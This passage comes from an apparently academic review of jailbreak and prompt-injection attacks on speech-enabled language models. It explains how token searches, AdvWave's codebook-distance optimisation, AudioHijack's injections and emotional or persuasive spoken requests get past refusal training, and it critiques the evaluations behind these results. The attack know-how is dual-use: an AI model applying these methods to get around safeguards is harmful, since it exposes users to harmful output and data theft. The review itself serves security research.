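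The search also took fewer rounds without the harmful speech in all six categories, averaging 262 rather than 363. Ma and colleagues suggest that the version without speech is faster because it doesn't have to preserve audio quality. However, the search they describe minimizes only the loss and has no term for audio quality. Another possible explanation is that the spoken question prompts the model to refuse, and the added tokens then have to overcome that refusal.

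A harmful opening may also lead to an answer with little useful detail. In the one answer that Ma and colleagues print, the model agrees to help, names the topic and lists eight steps, but all of them are too general to be usable. A rater looking for compliance would count this answer as a success, but one looking for useful detail might not.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu, Bowen and colleagues, 2024) found that existing evaluation methods greatly overstated jailbreak success compared with human judgments. It also found that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, so it may agree to help but do it badly. In the paper's alternative method, a judge records whether the answer refuses and rates how convincing and how specific it is on scales from 1 to 5 (the prompt is printed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026). *An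 Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that this method performed consistently well on two datasets, and that the choice of evaluator can change a study's conclusions.

Scoring the SpeechGPT answers this way could lower all the rates, perhaps most for the two token searches, because both optimize for the opening of the answer. Manual judging may have caught empty answers, but readers can't check this without the criteria.

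The low success rate for plain speech is also ambiguous, because SpeechGPT handles speech poorly in general and may have misunderstood some of the questions. The rate may then have risen from 0.23 to 0.89 partly because the target made the topic clear, and not only because the attack overcame refusals. Separate counts of refusals and off-topic answers would have distinguished the two explanations, but Ma and colleagues report only success rates.

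It is also unclear how much safety training the attacks had to overcome. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe three stages of training for SpeechGPT and present none of them as safety training. Their evidence that the model is harmless is a few sample dialogues, including one in which it advises a user against cheating their parents.

### Tokens or sound?

A high success rate on token sequences would matter less if the attack stopped working once the tokens were converted to sound. A microphone can deliver only a realizable sequence, meaning one that the tokenizer can produce from some waveform. So it matters whether Ma and colleagues scored the tokens that the search found or the sound they made from them.

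For optimized tokens alone, they state that they converted the tokens to audio and ran the model again. They are less explicit about the full attack, but another experiment strongly suggests they did the same. In that experiment, the success rate rose as they raised the limit on noise added while reconstructing the audio, to over 93% at one setting. The noise plays no part in the token search, so it could affect the success rate only if they scored the reconstructed audio. The 0.89 most likely refers to audio as well.

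That sound still reached the model as a digital file. In slides for a talk on *Audio Jailbreak Attacks*, Ma and colleagues list real-world playback as future work, along with better audio quality and transfer to other models. They also claim that success approaches 100% with unlimited tokens, but the slides include no data for this.

### No replication so far

No one appears to have published a replication of this search on a newer token-based model such as GLM-4-Voice. In their May 2026 survey, Feng and colleagues list this attack as the only one that searches over discrete speech tokens, but they don't include it in their own experiments on ten models. Chen, Song and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they consider it specific to SpeechGPT. JALMBench covers three token-based models (SpeechGPT, Spirit LM and GLM-4-Voice), but none of its eight attacks searches over tokens.

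Chen, Song and colleagues attacked SpeechGPT and another token-based model, ICHIGO, with waveforms optimized on continuous models. Between 9% and 21% of prompts worked on SpeechGPT at least once in ten tries, and between 15% and 37% on ICHIGO, depending on which model was used for the optimization. These figures measure how well signal-level attacks transfer to the two models, but they don't measure how well a search of ICHIGO's own codebook would work.

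The evidence for token-level attacks thus comes from one early model and 60 questions. Newer tokenizers differ from SpeechGPT's in ways that could help or hinder an attacker. For example, GLM-4-Voice's tokenizer derives from a speech recognizer, while SpeechGPT's uses an encoder trained without transcripts.

More recent work shows that small changes in sound can disrupt a newer tokenizer. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) optimized waveform changes against several speech encoders at once, including S3Tokenizer. The changes produced a token error rate of 99.88% on S3Tokenizer, compared with 56.12% for random noise of the same energy. The attack was meant to make speech systems misinterpret speech, so any wrong token would do. A jailbreak found by token search has to meet a much stricter requirement, because the sound must produce particular tokens.

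## How an attack on tokens becomes an attack in sound

To use a sequence from a token search, an attacker who can only submit audio needs a waveform that the speech tokenizer converts into that same sequence. If at least one such waveform exists, the sequence is realizable:

$$T(a)=s\quad\text{for some valid waveform }a$$

Here s is the token sequence and T is the tokenizer. A waveform is valid if an audio file can store it, which mainly means that no sample exceeds the largest allowed value.

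Some token sequences are easy to rule out as audio attacks. SpeechGPT's tokenizer deletes immediate repeats, so no recording can produce the same token twice in a row. Someone running the model on their own machine could enter a sequence with repeats directly, and it might even work as a jailbreak.

For most token sequences, it is hard to tell whether any waveform would produce them. An attacker can adjust many audio samples for every GLM-4-Voice token, but each token also depends on the surrounding audio, so a change that corrects one token can make others wrong. A token search may also end at a sequence that real speech never produces, which may have no matching waveform.

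After a vocoder converts the tokens to sound, the tokenizer may not convert that sound back into the same tokens. So in their attack on SpeechGPT, Ma and colleagues adjust noise in the vocoder's output until the tokenizer returns the sequence they want.

### Why the gradient vanishes

Finding the right waveform is difficult because a small improvement can leave the token unchanged. Suppose a codebook has only two entries, token 0 at 0 and token 1 at 1, so the boundary between their cells lies at 0.5. If the encoder produces a feature of 0.30, a change in the sound that raises the feature by 0.10 still gives token 0, while one that raises it by 0.21 gives token 1.

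| Feature | Squared distance to 0 | Squared distance to 1 | A discrete model receives | A continuous model receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.49 | Token 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 (moved by 0.10) | 0.16 | 0.36 | Token 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.51 (moved by 0.21) | 0.26 | 0.24 | Token 1 | 0.51 |

Only the larger change alters what the discrete model receives.

Now suppose the attacker's loss is (z − 1)², where z is the number that reaches the language model. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to the feature x is

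$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dx}=\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dz}\cdot\frac{dz}{dx}$$

In a continuous model z equals x, so the last factor is 1. The slope at 0.30 is −1.4, and because it is negative, raising the feature lowers the loss. In the discrete model z stays at 0 for every feature below 0.5, so the last factor is 0 and the whole slope is 0. Raising the feature just past the boundary would lower the loss from 1 to 0, but the zero gradient at 0.30 doesn't show which way to move the feature. At the boundary itself the slope is undefined.

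*AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, ICLR 2025) calls this problem "gradient shattering". One response is to work with the features before they reach the quantizer, as Zhang, Mi and colleagues do to garble speech. For a jailbreak, the attacker also has to know which features to aim for.

### Tokens first, then sound

AdvWave is a white-box attack that uses different parts of the model in two stages. The attacker first searches, without considering sound, for tokens that make the language model likely to open with a chosen reply. The attacker then sets the language model aside and adjusts a waveform until the encoder's features fall into the codebook cells of those tokens.

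The second stage has a usable gradient because it scores distances to codebook entries, which change smoothly, instead of the tokens themselves. For each frame, the score compares the feature's squared distance to the intended entry with its squared distance to the nearest other entry. If the attacker wants token 1 in the toy codebook, a feature at 0.30 gives a difference of 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40. At 0.40 the token is still wrong, but the difference is down to 0.20. At 0.51 the difference is slightly negative, and the tokenizer returns token 1.

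Kang and colleagues also require each feature to land inside the intended cell by a margin, which should make the result less fragile. A feature at 0.51 returns to token 0 if something lowers it by 0.02, whereas a feature at 0.70 can fall by almost 0.20 before the token changes.

The finished sound may still not produce the chosen tokens. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the first stage picks tokens only for their effect on the reply, without checking that a sound can produce them. The second stage then treats every frame alike, although a wrong token might ruin the jailbreak in one frame and make no difference in another. Kang and colleagues don't report how often the finished sound produced the intended tokens. When the attack fails on SpeechGPT, the chosen tokens may have been too weak to jailbreak the model, or the sound may not have produced them.

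The attack puts the optimized part after the spoken request and leaves the request itself unchanged. This is partly to avoid false successes, in which a change to the request alters its meaning and the model answers a different question.

The added sound also has to pass for background noise. The researchers found that it often sounded "screechy" without this requirement, so they used an audio language model as a classifier to steer it towards a car horn, a dog bark or the hum of an air conditioner. This narrows the choice of waveforms further, but the success rate on Qwen2-Audio stayed about the same. AdvWave's stealth scores were between 0.70 and 0.72 out of 1, averaged from two signal measurements and the ratings of two people, and anyone listening would still hear the harmful request before the noise. The abstract's description of the results as indistinguishable from natural sounds therefore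 seems too strong.

SpeechGPT often repeats a request before answering it, while Qwen2-Audio tends to answer directly. Kang and colleagues therefore based each target reply on how the model opens its replies to similar but harmless requests. When they used "Sure!" as the target for every request instead, the attack succeeded less often on all three models they tested.

An attack on a model without quantization doesn't need the two stages, because the attacker can follow the gradient from the reply back to the waveform, as in the other signal-level attacks. Kang and colleagues name SALMONN as such a model. Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni also take in continuous features, yet Kang and colleagues credit the two-stage method for a successful example on Qwen2-Audio, which has no speech codebook. It's unclear what they ran on those two models, and Chen, Song and colleagues, who wanted to include AdvWave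 in a comparison, found that its code was not public and the attack was hard to reproduce. Of AdvWave's three results, only the one on SpeechGPT can therefore count as evidence that an attack on tokens still works after conversion into sound.

### Results on 520 spoken requests

Kang and colleagues used a speech synthesizer to read 520 harmful requests aloud and tested each with and without the attack. They also tested three text jailbreaks read aloud, which were optimized on the type of text model underlying each system, without feedback from the audio model. The table gives attack success rates as judged by a language model fine-tuned for that task.

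| Model | Input representation | Plain speech | Best spoken text jailbreak | AdvWave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | Discrete tokens | 0.053 | 0.170 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous features | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.884 |
| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous features | 0.523 | 0.546 | 0.751 |

SpeechGPT gave harmful answers to about 314 of 520 requests, up from about 28. The margin of error on the higher rate is about 0.04, compared with 0.08 in Ma and colleagues' test on 60 questions. An answer counted only if the judge found that it was harmful and matched the request, which addresses one of the doubts about that earlier test.

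Kang and colleagues report a second success rate, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of stock refusals. By this measure, SpeechGPT refused 93.5% of the plain requests. This suggests that the attack did have refusals to overcome, though the list includes "I'm sorry", which the model might also say when it fails to understand. Under attack, 64.3% of answers contained no stock refusal and 60.3% counted as harmful, so few of the answers without a stock refusal were empty or off-topic.

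Chen, Kim and colleagues also found a large rise over plain speech when they audited AdvWave-P, which gives the Qwen2-Audio result some independent support. But in Kang and colleagues' test, a text jailbreak read aloud reached 0.723, so much of what AdvWave achieved on Qwen2-Audio was possible without optimizing any sound.

### Why the LLaMA-Omni result is weaker than it looks

The attack drew harmful answers from LLaMA-Omni on 75.1% of requests (about 391), but the model also gave harmful answers to 52.3% of the plain recordings (about 272). Up to 70% of the attack's successes could therefore be requests that needed no attack.

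The attack's role looks even smaller when refusals are counted. LLaMA-Omni gave a stock refusal to only 7.2% of the plain requests, or about 37. The attack added about 119 harmful answers, so at least 82 of them were to requests that hadn't received a stock refusal. In those cases, the attack probably turned a vague or irrelevant answer into a harmful one, though some of the earlier answers may have been refusals in words that weren't on the list of stock phrases.

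Both of Kang and colleagues' figures for LLaMA-Omni are too high if their judge counts the model's empty agreement as compliance, as Fang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge did.

Peng and colleagues attribute the high success rates of speech attacks on LLaMA-Omni to insufficient safety training on audio input. That explanation fits the high success rate for plain speech, which Chen, Kim and colleagues also found, as did Fang and colleagues.

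A fairer measure would ask how many of the requests that failed as plain speech succeeded under attack. Kang and colleagues don't report results for individual requests, but their totals allow a lower limit:

$$\text{share converted}\ \ge\ \frac{\text{attack rate}-\text{plain rate}}{1-\text{plain rate}}$$

For LLaMA-Omni this gives 0.228 / 0.477, or about 48%. The lower limits for SpeechGPT and Qwen2-Audio are 58% and 88%. The true shares would be higher if the attack also made some requests fail that had worked as plain speech.

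Chen, Song and colleagues correct their measure in a similar way, by leaving out prompts that work without an attack. Their attack, with the user as attacker, succeeded on 46% to 64% of prompts on LLaMA-Omni, depending on the kind of sound. That was their weakest result on any of eight continuous models, and it is consistent with the limit of 48%.

### What "works at both levels" can mean

The statement that audio jailbreaks work at both the waveform level and the token level can mean three things. One framework may have separate versions for continuous and discrete models, one attack may begin as tokens and end as sound, or one audio file may succeed against both kinds of model. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

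AdvWave has a version for each model design, with two stages for SpeechGPT and a direct method for continuous models. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, on 13 models that take in discrete tokens, continuous features or a combination. Its framework, AudioHijack, optimizes the waveform end to end, without a separate search for tokens.

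Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate a gradient through the codebook by replacing the tokenizer's deterministic choice of token with a form of random sampling. In a simplified version of the toy codebook, suppose a feature of 0.30 gives token 1 with a probability of 30%, and a feature of 0.40 gives it with a probability of 40%. Moving the feature from 0.30 to 0.40 then changes the expected loss, even though the feature hasn't crossed 0.5. The estimate is only approximate, because the real tokenizer still chooses deterministically. But the method produces a waveform directly, so the tokens in the final test are always ones that real audio can produce.

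When tested with user requests that were not used to optimize them, the attacks had average success rates of 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour. One of the models was GLM-4-Voice, which has a newer tokenizer than SpeechGPT, so optimized sound can evidently steer a model's output through a modern codebook.

However, these attacks were prompt injections, not jailbreaks. In this kind of attack, a third party tampers with a recording that someone else gives to the model, such as a meeting to transcribe, and the model follows the attacker's instructions. Chen, Wang and colleagues note that the model's answer may comply with safety policies and still do damage, for example by sending out the user's data. The attacks' success rates therefore don't measure how well refusal training holds up. The attacker also knows the model's architecture and parameters, and can adapt each attack to the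 model.

Of the attacks covered so far, only Ma and colleagues' token search and AdvWave begin as tokens and end as sound, and in both cases the discrete-token model was SpeechGPT. Their success rates, 0.89 and 0.603 respectively, aren't comparable because the studies used different requests and judges, and plain speech already succeeded more often in Ma and colleagues' test (0.23, against 0.053 in AdvWave's). AdvWave also had to make its sound resemble background noise. But both attacks raised the success rate by more than 50 percentage points, which is strong evidence that converting a token attack into sound can work on SpeechGPT. Whether it would work as well on a newer tokenizer is unknown.

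The most demanding claim is that one audio file can succeed against both designs. Such a file would matter most to an attacker who doesn't know how a target takes in speech. In February 2025, Gupta and colleagues called transfer between models an interesting question for follow-up work, noting that image jailbreaks transfer poorly while text jailbreaks transfer better.

Chen, Song and colleagues came close to testing the claim when they tried recordings made on continuous models against SpeechGPT and ICHIGO. On SpeechGPT, 9% to 21% of prompts worked at least once in ten tries, but only 1.4% to 5.0% of individual tries worked. On ICHIGO, the rates for prompts and individual tries were the same, 15% to 37%.

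These percentages come from small numbers of prompts. Chen, Song and colleagues began with 50 prompts and left out those that worked without an attack. Every percentage for ICHIGO is a multiple of 1/27, and all but one of those for SpeechGPT are multiples of 1/44, which suggests that 27 prompts remained for ICHIGO and 44 for SpeechGPT. The attacks would then have succeeded on 4 to 10 prompts for ICHIGO and 4 to 9 for SpeechGPT.

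The successes on SpeechGPT may also be due to chance, because the success rate for individual tries was low. If each try had an independent 2% chance of success even without the attack, about 18% of prompts (1 − 0.98¹⁰) would work at least once in ten tries. Chen, Song and colleagues' screening should have removed many of the prompts that sometimes work without the attack, but how many depends on the number of screening tries. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the ICHIGO result, because the success rates for individual tries and for prompts were identical, so each prompt apparently had the same outcome every time. Random noise of the same strength as the attack might still have changed some of those outcomes, and the transfer results include no control for this.

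The test also doesn't show how often the same file works on both the continuous model used to make it and the model it is later tried on. A recording that works on SpeechGPT may have failed on the continuous model. If 60% of files work on one model and 20% on another, anywhere from none to 20% could work on both. Among the prompts that remained, joint success is therefore at most 37% for ICHIGO and 21% for SpeechGPT.

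Attacks also transfer poorly between continuous models. Recordings made on the other continuous models worked on at most 4% of prompts on Qwen2-Audio. On GPT-4o-Audio, a commercial model from OpenAI, none worked when the attacker was the user. In the easier bystander setting, where a fixed rude reply counts as success, they worked on between 13% and 34% of prompts. Because GPT-4o-Audio is closed, we can't attribute these results to a discrete or continuous design.

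A direct test would use requests that both a continuous and a discrete model refuse as plain speech. Researchers would play the same optimized file to both models, repeat the test with random noise of equal strength, and report how many files worked on both. The transfer results make it plausible that some files would work on both models, particularly for ICHIGO, but they don't establish that any did.

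## Whether text safeguards carry over to speech

Optimized sound can get a model to answer a harmful request, but so can optimized text. To say that speech bypasses safeguards which hold for text is to make a stronger claim, with four premises:

1. The model refuses the request when it arrives as text.
2. The model complies when the request arrives as speech.
3. The representation makes the difference, not the wording.
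4. This happens in continuous and discrete models alike.

If the model already answers the request in writing, there is no safeguard to bypass. An attack that succeeds because it rewords the request might work just as well in writing.

### Plain requests, written and spoken

Peng and colleagues designed JALMBench to give models the same harmful requests as text and as speech. They drew 246 requests from four existing collections, leaving out near-duplicates and items that weren't harmful. They tested twelve models: seven that take in audio as continuous features, three that take it in as discrete tokens, and two commercial systems from late 2024 (GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Six models require audio with every input, so Peng and colleagues added one second of silence to their written requests.

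With GPT-4o as judge, the attack success rate averaged 17.0% for text and 21.5% for speech. About one in six written requests therefore got a harmful answer without any jailbreak, and in those cases there was no working text safeguard to carry over to speech.

| Model | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6% | 58.9% |
| VITA-1.0 | 12.6% | 41.5% |
| Spirit LM | 56.1% | 27.2% |
| SpeechGPT | 29.8% | 20.7% |
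| Average of the other eight | 12.1% | 13.7% |

LLaMA-Omni is the clearest case of a safeguard that didn't carry over. For at least 49% of the requests, or about 121, it gave a harmless answer to the text version and a harmful answer to the spoken version. The higher average for speech is entirely due to LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0. Without them, the average is 18.2% for text and 15.8% for speech. But that reversal comes from Spirit LM and SpeechGPT, which may have misrecognized many of the spoken requests.

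On each of the other eight models, speech raised the success rate by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points, or one to eight requests. Differences this small could be due to chance on any one model, but they all go in the same direction, so speech probably weakens refusals slightly. The figure for GLM-4-Voice is uncertain because the paper gives its speech rate as 19.5% in one place and 26.4% in another. The 21.5% average uses the lower rate.

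These results don't support the premise that continuous and discrete models behave alike. Both models with large increases use continuous features. None of the three token-based models shows a clear increase, unless the higher figure for GLM-4-Voice is right. Optimized attacks have succeeded against both designs, but their success doesn't show how either design responds to an ordinary spoken request.

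Newer models refuse plain requests more reliably in both text and speech. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful requests to five models, including Qwen3-Omni and a June 2025 version of GPT-4o-Audio. The answers' average harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1 with the StrongREJECT method, was 0.04 for text and 0.05 for speech. Yet the share of answers without a stock refusal rose from 10% for text to 26% for speech. Speech evidently disrupted the models' usual refusals without producing much more harmful content, perhaps because the models misheard some requests.

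### What the 96.2% for AdvWave measures

JALMBench's highest average, 96.2%, comes from the black-box variant of AdvWave, which doesn't optimize a waveform. Peng and colleagues nonetheless treat it as evidence that safeguards fail when an attacker manipulates the sound directly.

In this variant, GPT-4o rewrites the request as text, and a synthesizer reads the new version to the model under attack. GPT-4o then scores the answer and uses the score to guide its next rewrite, for up to 30 rounds. The method produces a spoken text jailbreak, so its success rate measures what persistent rewording can achieve. (Peng and colleagues' run of the white-box version averaged 81.2% on three models.)

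The 96.2% figure may also be somewhat too high. GPT-4o used the same scoring instructions to guide the rewriting and to decide whether the attack had worked, so the search could have favored requests that GPT-4o wrongly scored as successes. The benchmark includes this attack only as audio, so we can't tell whether the rewritten requests would have worked equally well in text form.

### Why a spoken jailbreak might work like a written one

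Chen, Yu and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect models to behave similarly with text and speech. Developers train end-to-end models so that a sentence produces similar internal states whether a user types it or says it. If this training works, jailbreaks should carry over from text to speech along with the model's other behaviour. The researchers call this the "alignment curse", where "alignment" refers to the match between speech and text, not to the model's agreement with human values.

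Let z be the model's internal state after it has processed a prompt. A collection of jailbreak prompts produces one distribution of z as text and another as speech. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart these distributions are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{speech}}\,\|\,P_{\text{text}})=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_{\text{speech}}}\left[\log\frac{P_{\text{speech}}(z)}{P_{\text{text}}(z)}\right]$$

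It is zero when they are identical. If it is at most δ, then

$$\left|\Pr(\text{unsafe answer}\mid\text{speech})-\Pr(\text{unsafe answer}\mid\text{text})\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}}$$

The proof has two steps. First, the model's probability of producing an unsafe answer from a given state z is between 0 and 1, so its average can differ between the two distributions by at most their total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that they assign to any event. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, the distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence.

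With δ = 0.02, the limit is √0.01 = 0.10, so a jailbreak that succeeds 84% of the time as text must succeed at least 74% of the time as speech. At δ = 2, the limit reaches 1, and the bound allows any success rate for speech.

Chen, Yu and colleagues estimated the divergence on two models by training a classifier to tell speech states from text states. The table compares the bound with their measured StrongREJECT scores. PAP rewrites a request using persuasion techniques, AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of jailbreak strategies, and ReNeLLM often disguises the request as a task such as completing code.

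| Model and jailbreak | Estimated KL | Largest gap allowed | Text score | Speech score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, ReNeLLM | 3.33 | No limit | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| InteractiveOmni, PAP | 3.40 | No limit | 0.83 | 0.35 |

The measured gaps of 0.09 and 0.25 are within the limits, which is encouraging for the theory, but the limits are uncertain. The divergence estimate uses internal states that were each compressed to 15 numbers. Compression can hide a difference between speech and text but can't create one, so the true divergence may be larger and the true limit looser.

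The same bound applies to refusals. If a model gives unsafe answers to at most a share ε of written requests, the share for their spoken versions is at most ε + √(δ/2). If ε and δ are both 0.02, the limit for speech is 0.12. This is six times the limit for text, so the guarantee is weak for a model that rarely fails. To guarantee an increase of at most one percentage point, δ would have to be 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002, a hundredth of the value estimated for PAP.

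An optimized waveform falls outside this argument because no written prompt has the same content. One could pair it with the transcript of the original request, but the attacker chose the perturbation to push the model away from its usual response to that request, so the divergence could be large enough to make the bound useless. Chen, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of refusals doesn't cover signal-level attacks that disrupt the match between speech and text.

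### Why some text jailbreaks fail when read aloud

An earlier test seems to contradict the alignment curse. Chen, Song and colleagues applied five text jailbreaks to 50 harmful requests and converted the results to synthetic speech. The jailbreaks succeeded 42.7% of the time on average as text, but only 9.1% as speech on end-to-end models (Mini-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and SpeechGPT). Four of the five spoken jailbreaks succeeded less often than the same requests spoken without a jailbreak.

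Length explains much of this. The jailbreaks wrap a short request in a long story, a role-play or a set of examples. Converted to speech, the four jailbreaks had average lengths of 41 to 136 seconds, but Whisper, the encoder in Qwen2-Audio, accepts only 30 seconds. For SpeechGPT, which has a limit of 512 tokens, the recordings averaged 1,175 to 4,082 tokens. In one example, Qwen2-Audio answered a question from the demonstration instead of the attacker's question that followed it.

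The fifth jailbreak was GCG, whose suffixes are partly lost when read aloud. They averaged 7% punctuation, and when Chen, Song and colleagues had Whisper transcribe the spoken versions, the word error rate was 49%. ReNeLLM has a similar problem in Chen, Yu and colleagues' study, because its prompts rely on brackets, comment signs and line breaks, which a synthesizer may leave out or read aloud by name.

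Both explanations concern the prompts, but the studies also used different models. In JALMBench, Peng and colleagues tried both kinds of jailbreak on the same models with the same synthesizer and judge, which helps to separate the effect of the prompts from that of the models. Each cell gives the success rate as text, then as speech.

| Jailbreak | Versions per request | SpeechGPT | Qwen2-Audio | Gemini 2.0 Flash | All twelve models |
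|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion (PAP) | 40 | 89.4%, 93.1% | 86.6%, 93.5% | 77.6%, 83.7% | 86.3%, 90.4% |
| Nested story | 1 | 73.6%, 13.8% | 62.2%, 28.9% | 15.0%, 31.7% | 36.8%, 21.8% |
| Role-play | 1 | 69.9%, 1.2% | 27.6%, 26.0% | 12.2%, 72.4% | 33.2%, 22.8% |
| Examples of harmful answers | 3 | 33.1%, 0.0% | 1.2%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 66.3% | 15.6%, 42.3% |

On SpeechGPT, persuasion worked slightly better as speech than as text, while the other three jailbreaks nearly or completely stopped working. Even on the same model, then, how well a jailbreak carries over to speech depends heavily on the type of prompt. A persuasive prompt makes its request in ordinary prose, so it may not depend on punctuation or on a question at the end. Persuasion also had 40 chances per request, which could hide a drop in how often each version works.

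The model matters too. Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more vulnerable to the spoken role-play than to the written one, which is strong evidence that a commercial model's refusals can weaken in speech. The 66.3% success rate of attacks with harmful examples on Gemini is harder to interpret. Nearly all of it comes from prompts with two examples, which succeeded 65.9% of the time, compared with 1.2% for one example and 0.4% for three. Peng and colleagues' judge could also give prohibited content a score of 4, which counts as a success, even if it didn't fulfil the request. A model that answered a question from the examples could therefore have counted as jailbroken.

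The findings of Chen, Song and colleagues are compatible with the alignment curse because the bound assumes that speech and text lead to similar internal states, and they won't if the model receives only part of the recording. A failed spoken jailbreak also doesn't show that a safeguard worked, since the model may never have processed the request.

Attackers can choose prompts that still work when read aloud. Chen, Yu and colleagues took PAP prompts that had worked well on Qwen3-Omni and played them to four other models. The average StrongREJECT score was 0.71, so an attacker with no text access to a voice service could prepare prompts on a different model.

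### The same words in a different delivery

A spoken request differs from a written one in its representation and in what the voice adds to the words. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) kept the words fixed and varied the delivery. A synthesizer read 100 harmful requests in six ways, and checks for quality, duplicates and accurate transcription removed five requests. An answer counted as harmful only if at least two of three automatic judges rated it harmful and it had substantial content.

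| Request to Qwen2-Audio | Harmful answers, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Written | 4 |
| Spoken neutrally | 4 |
| Panic | 38 |
| Anger | 35 |
| Fast | 32 |
| Commanding | 29 |
| Whisper | 28 |

Neutral speech didn't change the total, which agrees with JALMBench's result for the same model (6.9% as text and 7.3% as speech). A panicked delivery raised the total from 4 to 38, far more than chance could explain. The neutral and panicked versions had the same words, synthetic voice and type of representation, so the switch from text to continuous features can't account for the increase on its own. But those features can carry panic in a way that a plain transcript can't, and the model's refusals evidently depend on what they carry.

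It's unclear which aspect of the delivery matters. Qian and Li suggest that Qwen2-Audio may treat distress as a sign that the speaker needs immediate help, or that its safety training included little emotional speech. The second explanation fits all the results better, because whispering and fast speech also raised success substantially. The commanding delivery used a different voice, which may have contributed to its effect. At least one of the six deliveries worked for 44 of the 95 requests, or 40 if the commanding delivery is excluded.

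Ordinary differences between voices matter much less. When Peng and colleagues varied the speaker's gender, accent and synthesizer, and also used recordings by six people, the average success rate across all twelve models stayed between 21.5% and 24.5%.

Qian and Li also compared emotional wording with emotional delivery. Emotional wording in a flat voice got 11 harmful answers, and neutral wording with emotional delivery got 44. This probably exaggerates the advantage of delivery, because the 44 counts every request on which any of six emotional deliveries worked. Delivery therefore seems to have had several tries per request, and the paper doesn't make clear how many the emotional wording had. Still, panic alone got 38 harmful answers with one try per request, and no other single delivery got more.

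The effect was smaller on GPT-4o, where at least one of the six deliveries worked for 15 of 95 requests (about 16%), compared with about 2% for neutral speech alone. In a small test with human speakers, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 25 of 60 panicked recordings, but the paper gives no neutral result for the same speakers. Qian and Li have not released the recordings, which makes the study harder to replicate. Their analysis of the model's internals also needs checking, because it assumes that Qwen2-Audio's language model has 28 layers, whereas the audit by Chen, Kim and colleagues covers 32.

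A cascade would remove most of these effects because its language model receives only a transcript, but this protection depends on the speech recognizer. Chen, Song and colleagues tested one cascade, FunAudioLLM, and found that plain harmful requests still succeeded more often as speech than as text. They suspect that errors in synthesis and recognition changed the wording. Text jailbreaks with ordinary wording also still worked on FunAudioLLM when read aloud, as expected, since it turns them back into text.

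Choosing a cascade need not mean giving up much capability. *AHELM* (2025), a benchmark from Stanford University and two partners, compared 14 audio language models with three cascades built from a speech recognizer and GPT-4o. The best cascade ranked 6th of the 17 systems, ahead of nine of the audio models. The recognizers were better at transcription and more robust to noise, though the cascades did poorly on music and other non-speech sounds. Safety is only one of the ten aspects combined in the ranking, so the ranking doesn't show whether cascades refuse harmful requests more reliably. The systems tested also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer audio models may have overtaken the cascades.

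### Giving text and speech attacks the same effort

Text safeguards also fail against a determined attacker, as Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 with optimized suffixes. To find out whether speech is more vulnerable than text, researchers have to put as much effort into the written attack as into the spoken one.

Many comparisons test an optimized attack against a plain request. In Chen, Kim and colleagues' test, an optimized perturbation raised the success rate on Qwen2-Audio from 0.8% to 76.7%. But persuasive text can also overcome the model's refusals. In JALMBench, 40 persuasive text versions of each request achieved a success rate of 86.6% on the same model, without access to its gradients. These figures don't show which attack is stronger, because the requests and judges were different.

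Best-of-N Jailbreaking has a similar imbalance. In Peng and colleagues' test, it reached an 89.0% success rate on GLM-4-Voice using 600 edited recordings of each request. The 18.7% rate for plain text on the same model comes from a single try.

Comparisons can also favor attacks that start from text by allowing them more attempts. Chen, Yu and colleagues conclude that text jailbreaks read aloud work as well as dedicated audio attacks, and often better. PAP averaged a score of 0.70 as speech, while the four audio attacks scored between 0.23 and 0.62. But the search for a PAP prompt could try up to 25 versions of each request, while the audio attacks used one to ten recordings. All four audio attacks were also black-box, so the comparison doesn't cover optimized waveforms.

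JALMBench's persuasion test comes closer to comparing text and speech at equal effort, because it used the same 40 versions of each request in both forms. The success rate was 86.3% for text and 90.4% for speech, and speech was ahead on 11 of the 12 models. This is consistent with the small increase for plain requests on most models. But both rates are near the maximum, so the test may hide a larger difference in how often a single version works. It also varied only the wording, so it can't show whether optimizing the sound gives an attacker a further advantage.

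A direct test would start with requests that a model refuses both in writing and in speech. Researchers would optimize added text for the written requests and an audio perturbation for the spoken ones, using the same target reply, number of passes through the model and judge. On a model that takes audio as continuous input, the audio attack would have an advantage, because gradients guide a search over sound more directly than a search over text tokens. If the audio attack succeeded more often for that reason, the weakness would be how easily an attacker can search the input, and training the model to refuse ordinary spoken requests might do little to fix it.

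## Whether discrete tokens make a model safer

Discrete speech tokens could make a model safer in two ways. If the model processes them much like text tokens, it might apply the refusals it learned from text to speech as well. In JALMBench, Peng and colleagues argue that refusals carry over better with discrete tokens. The codebook might also filter out an attacker's perturbation, because a small change in the sound often leaves a token unchanged. Most of the evidence on filtering comes from speech recognition.

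### JALMBench's case for discrete tokens

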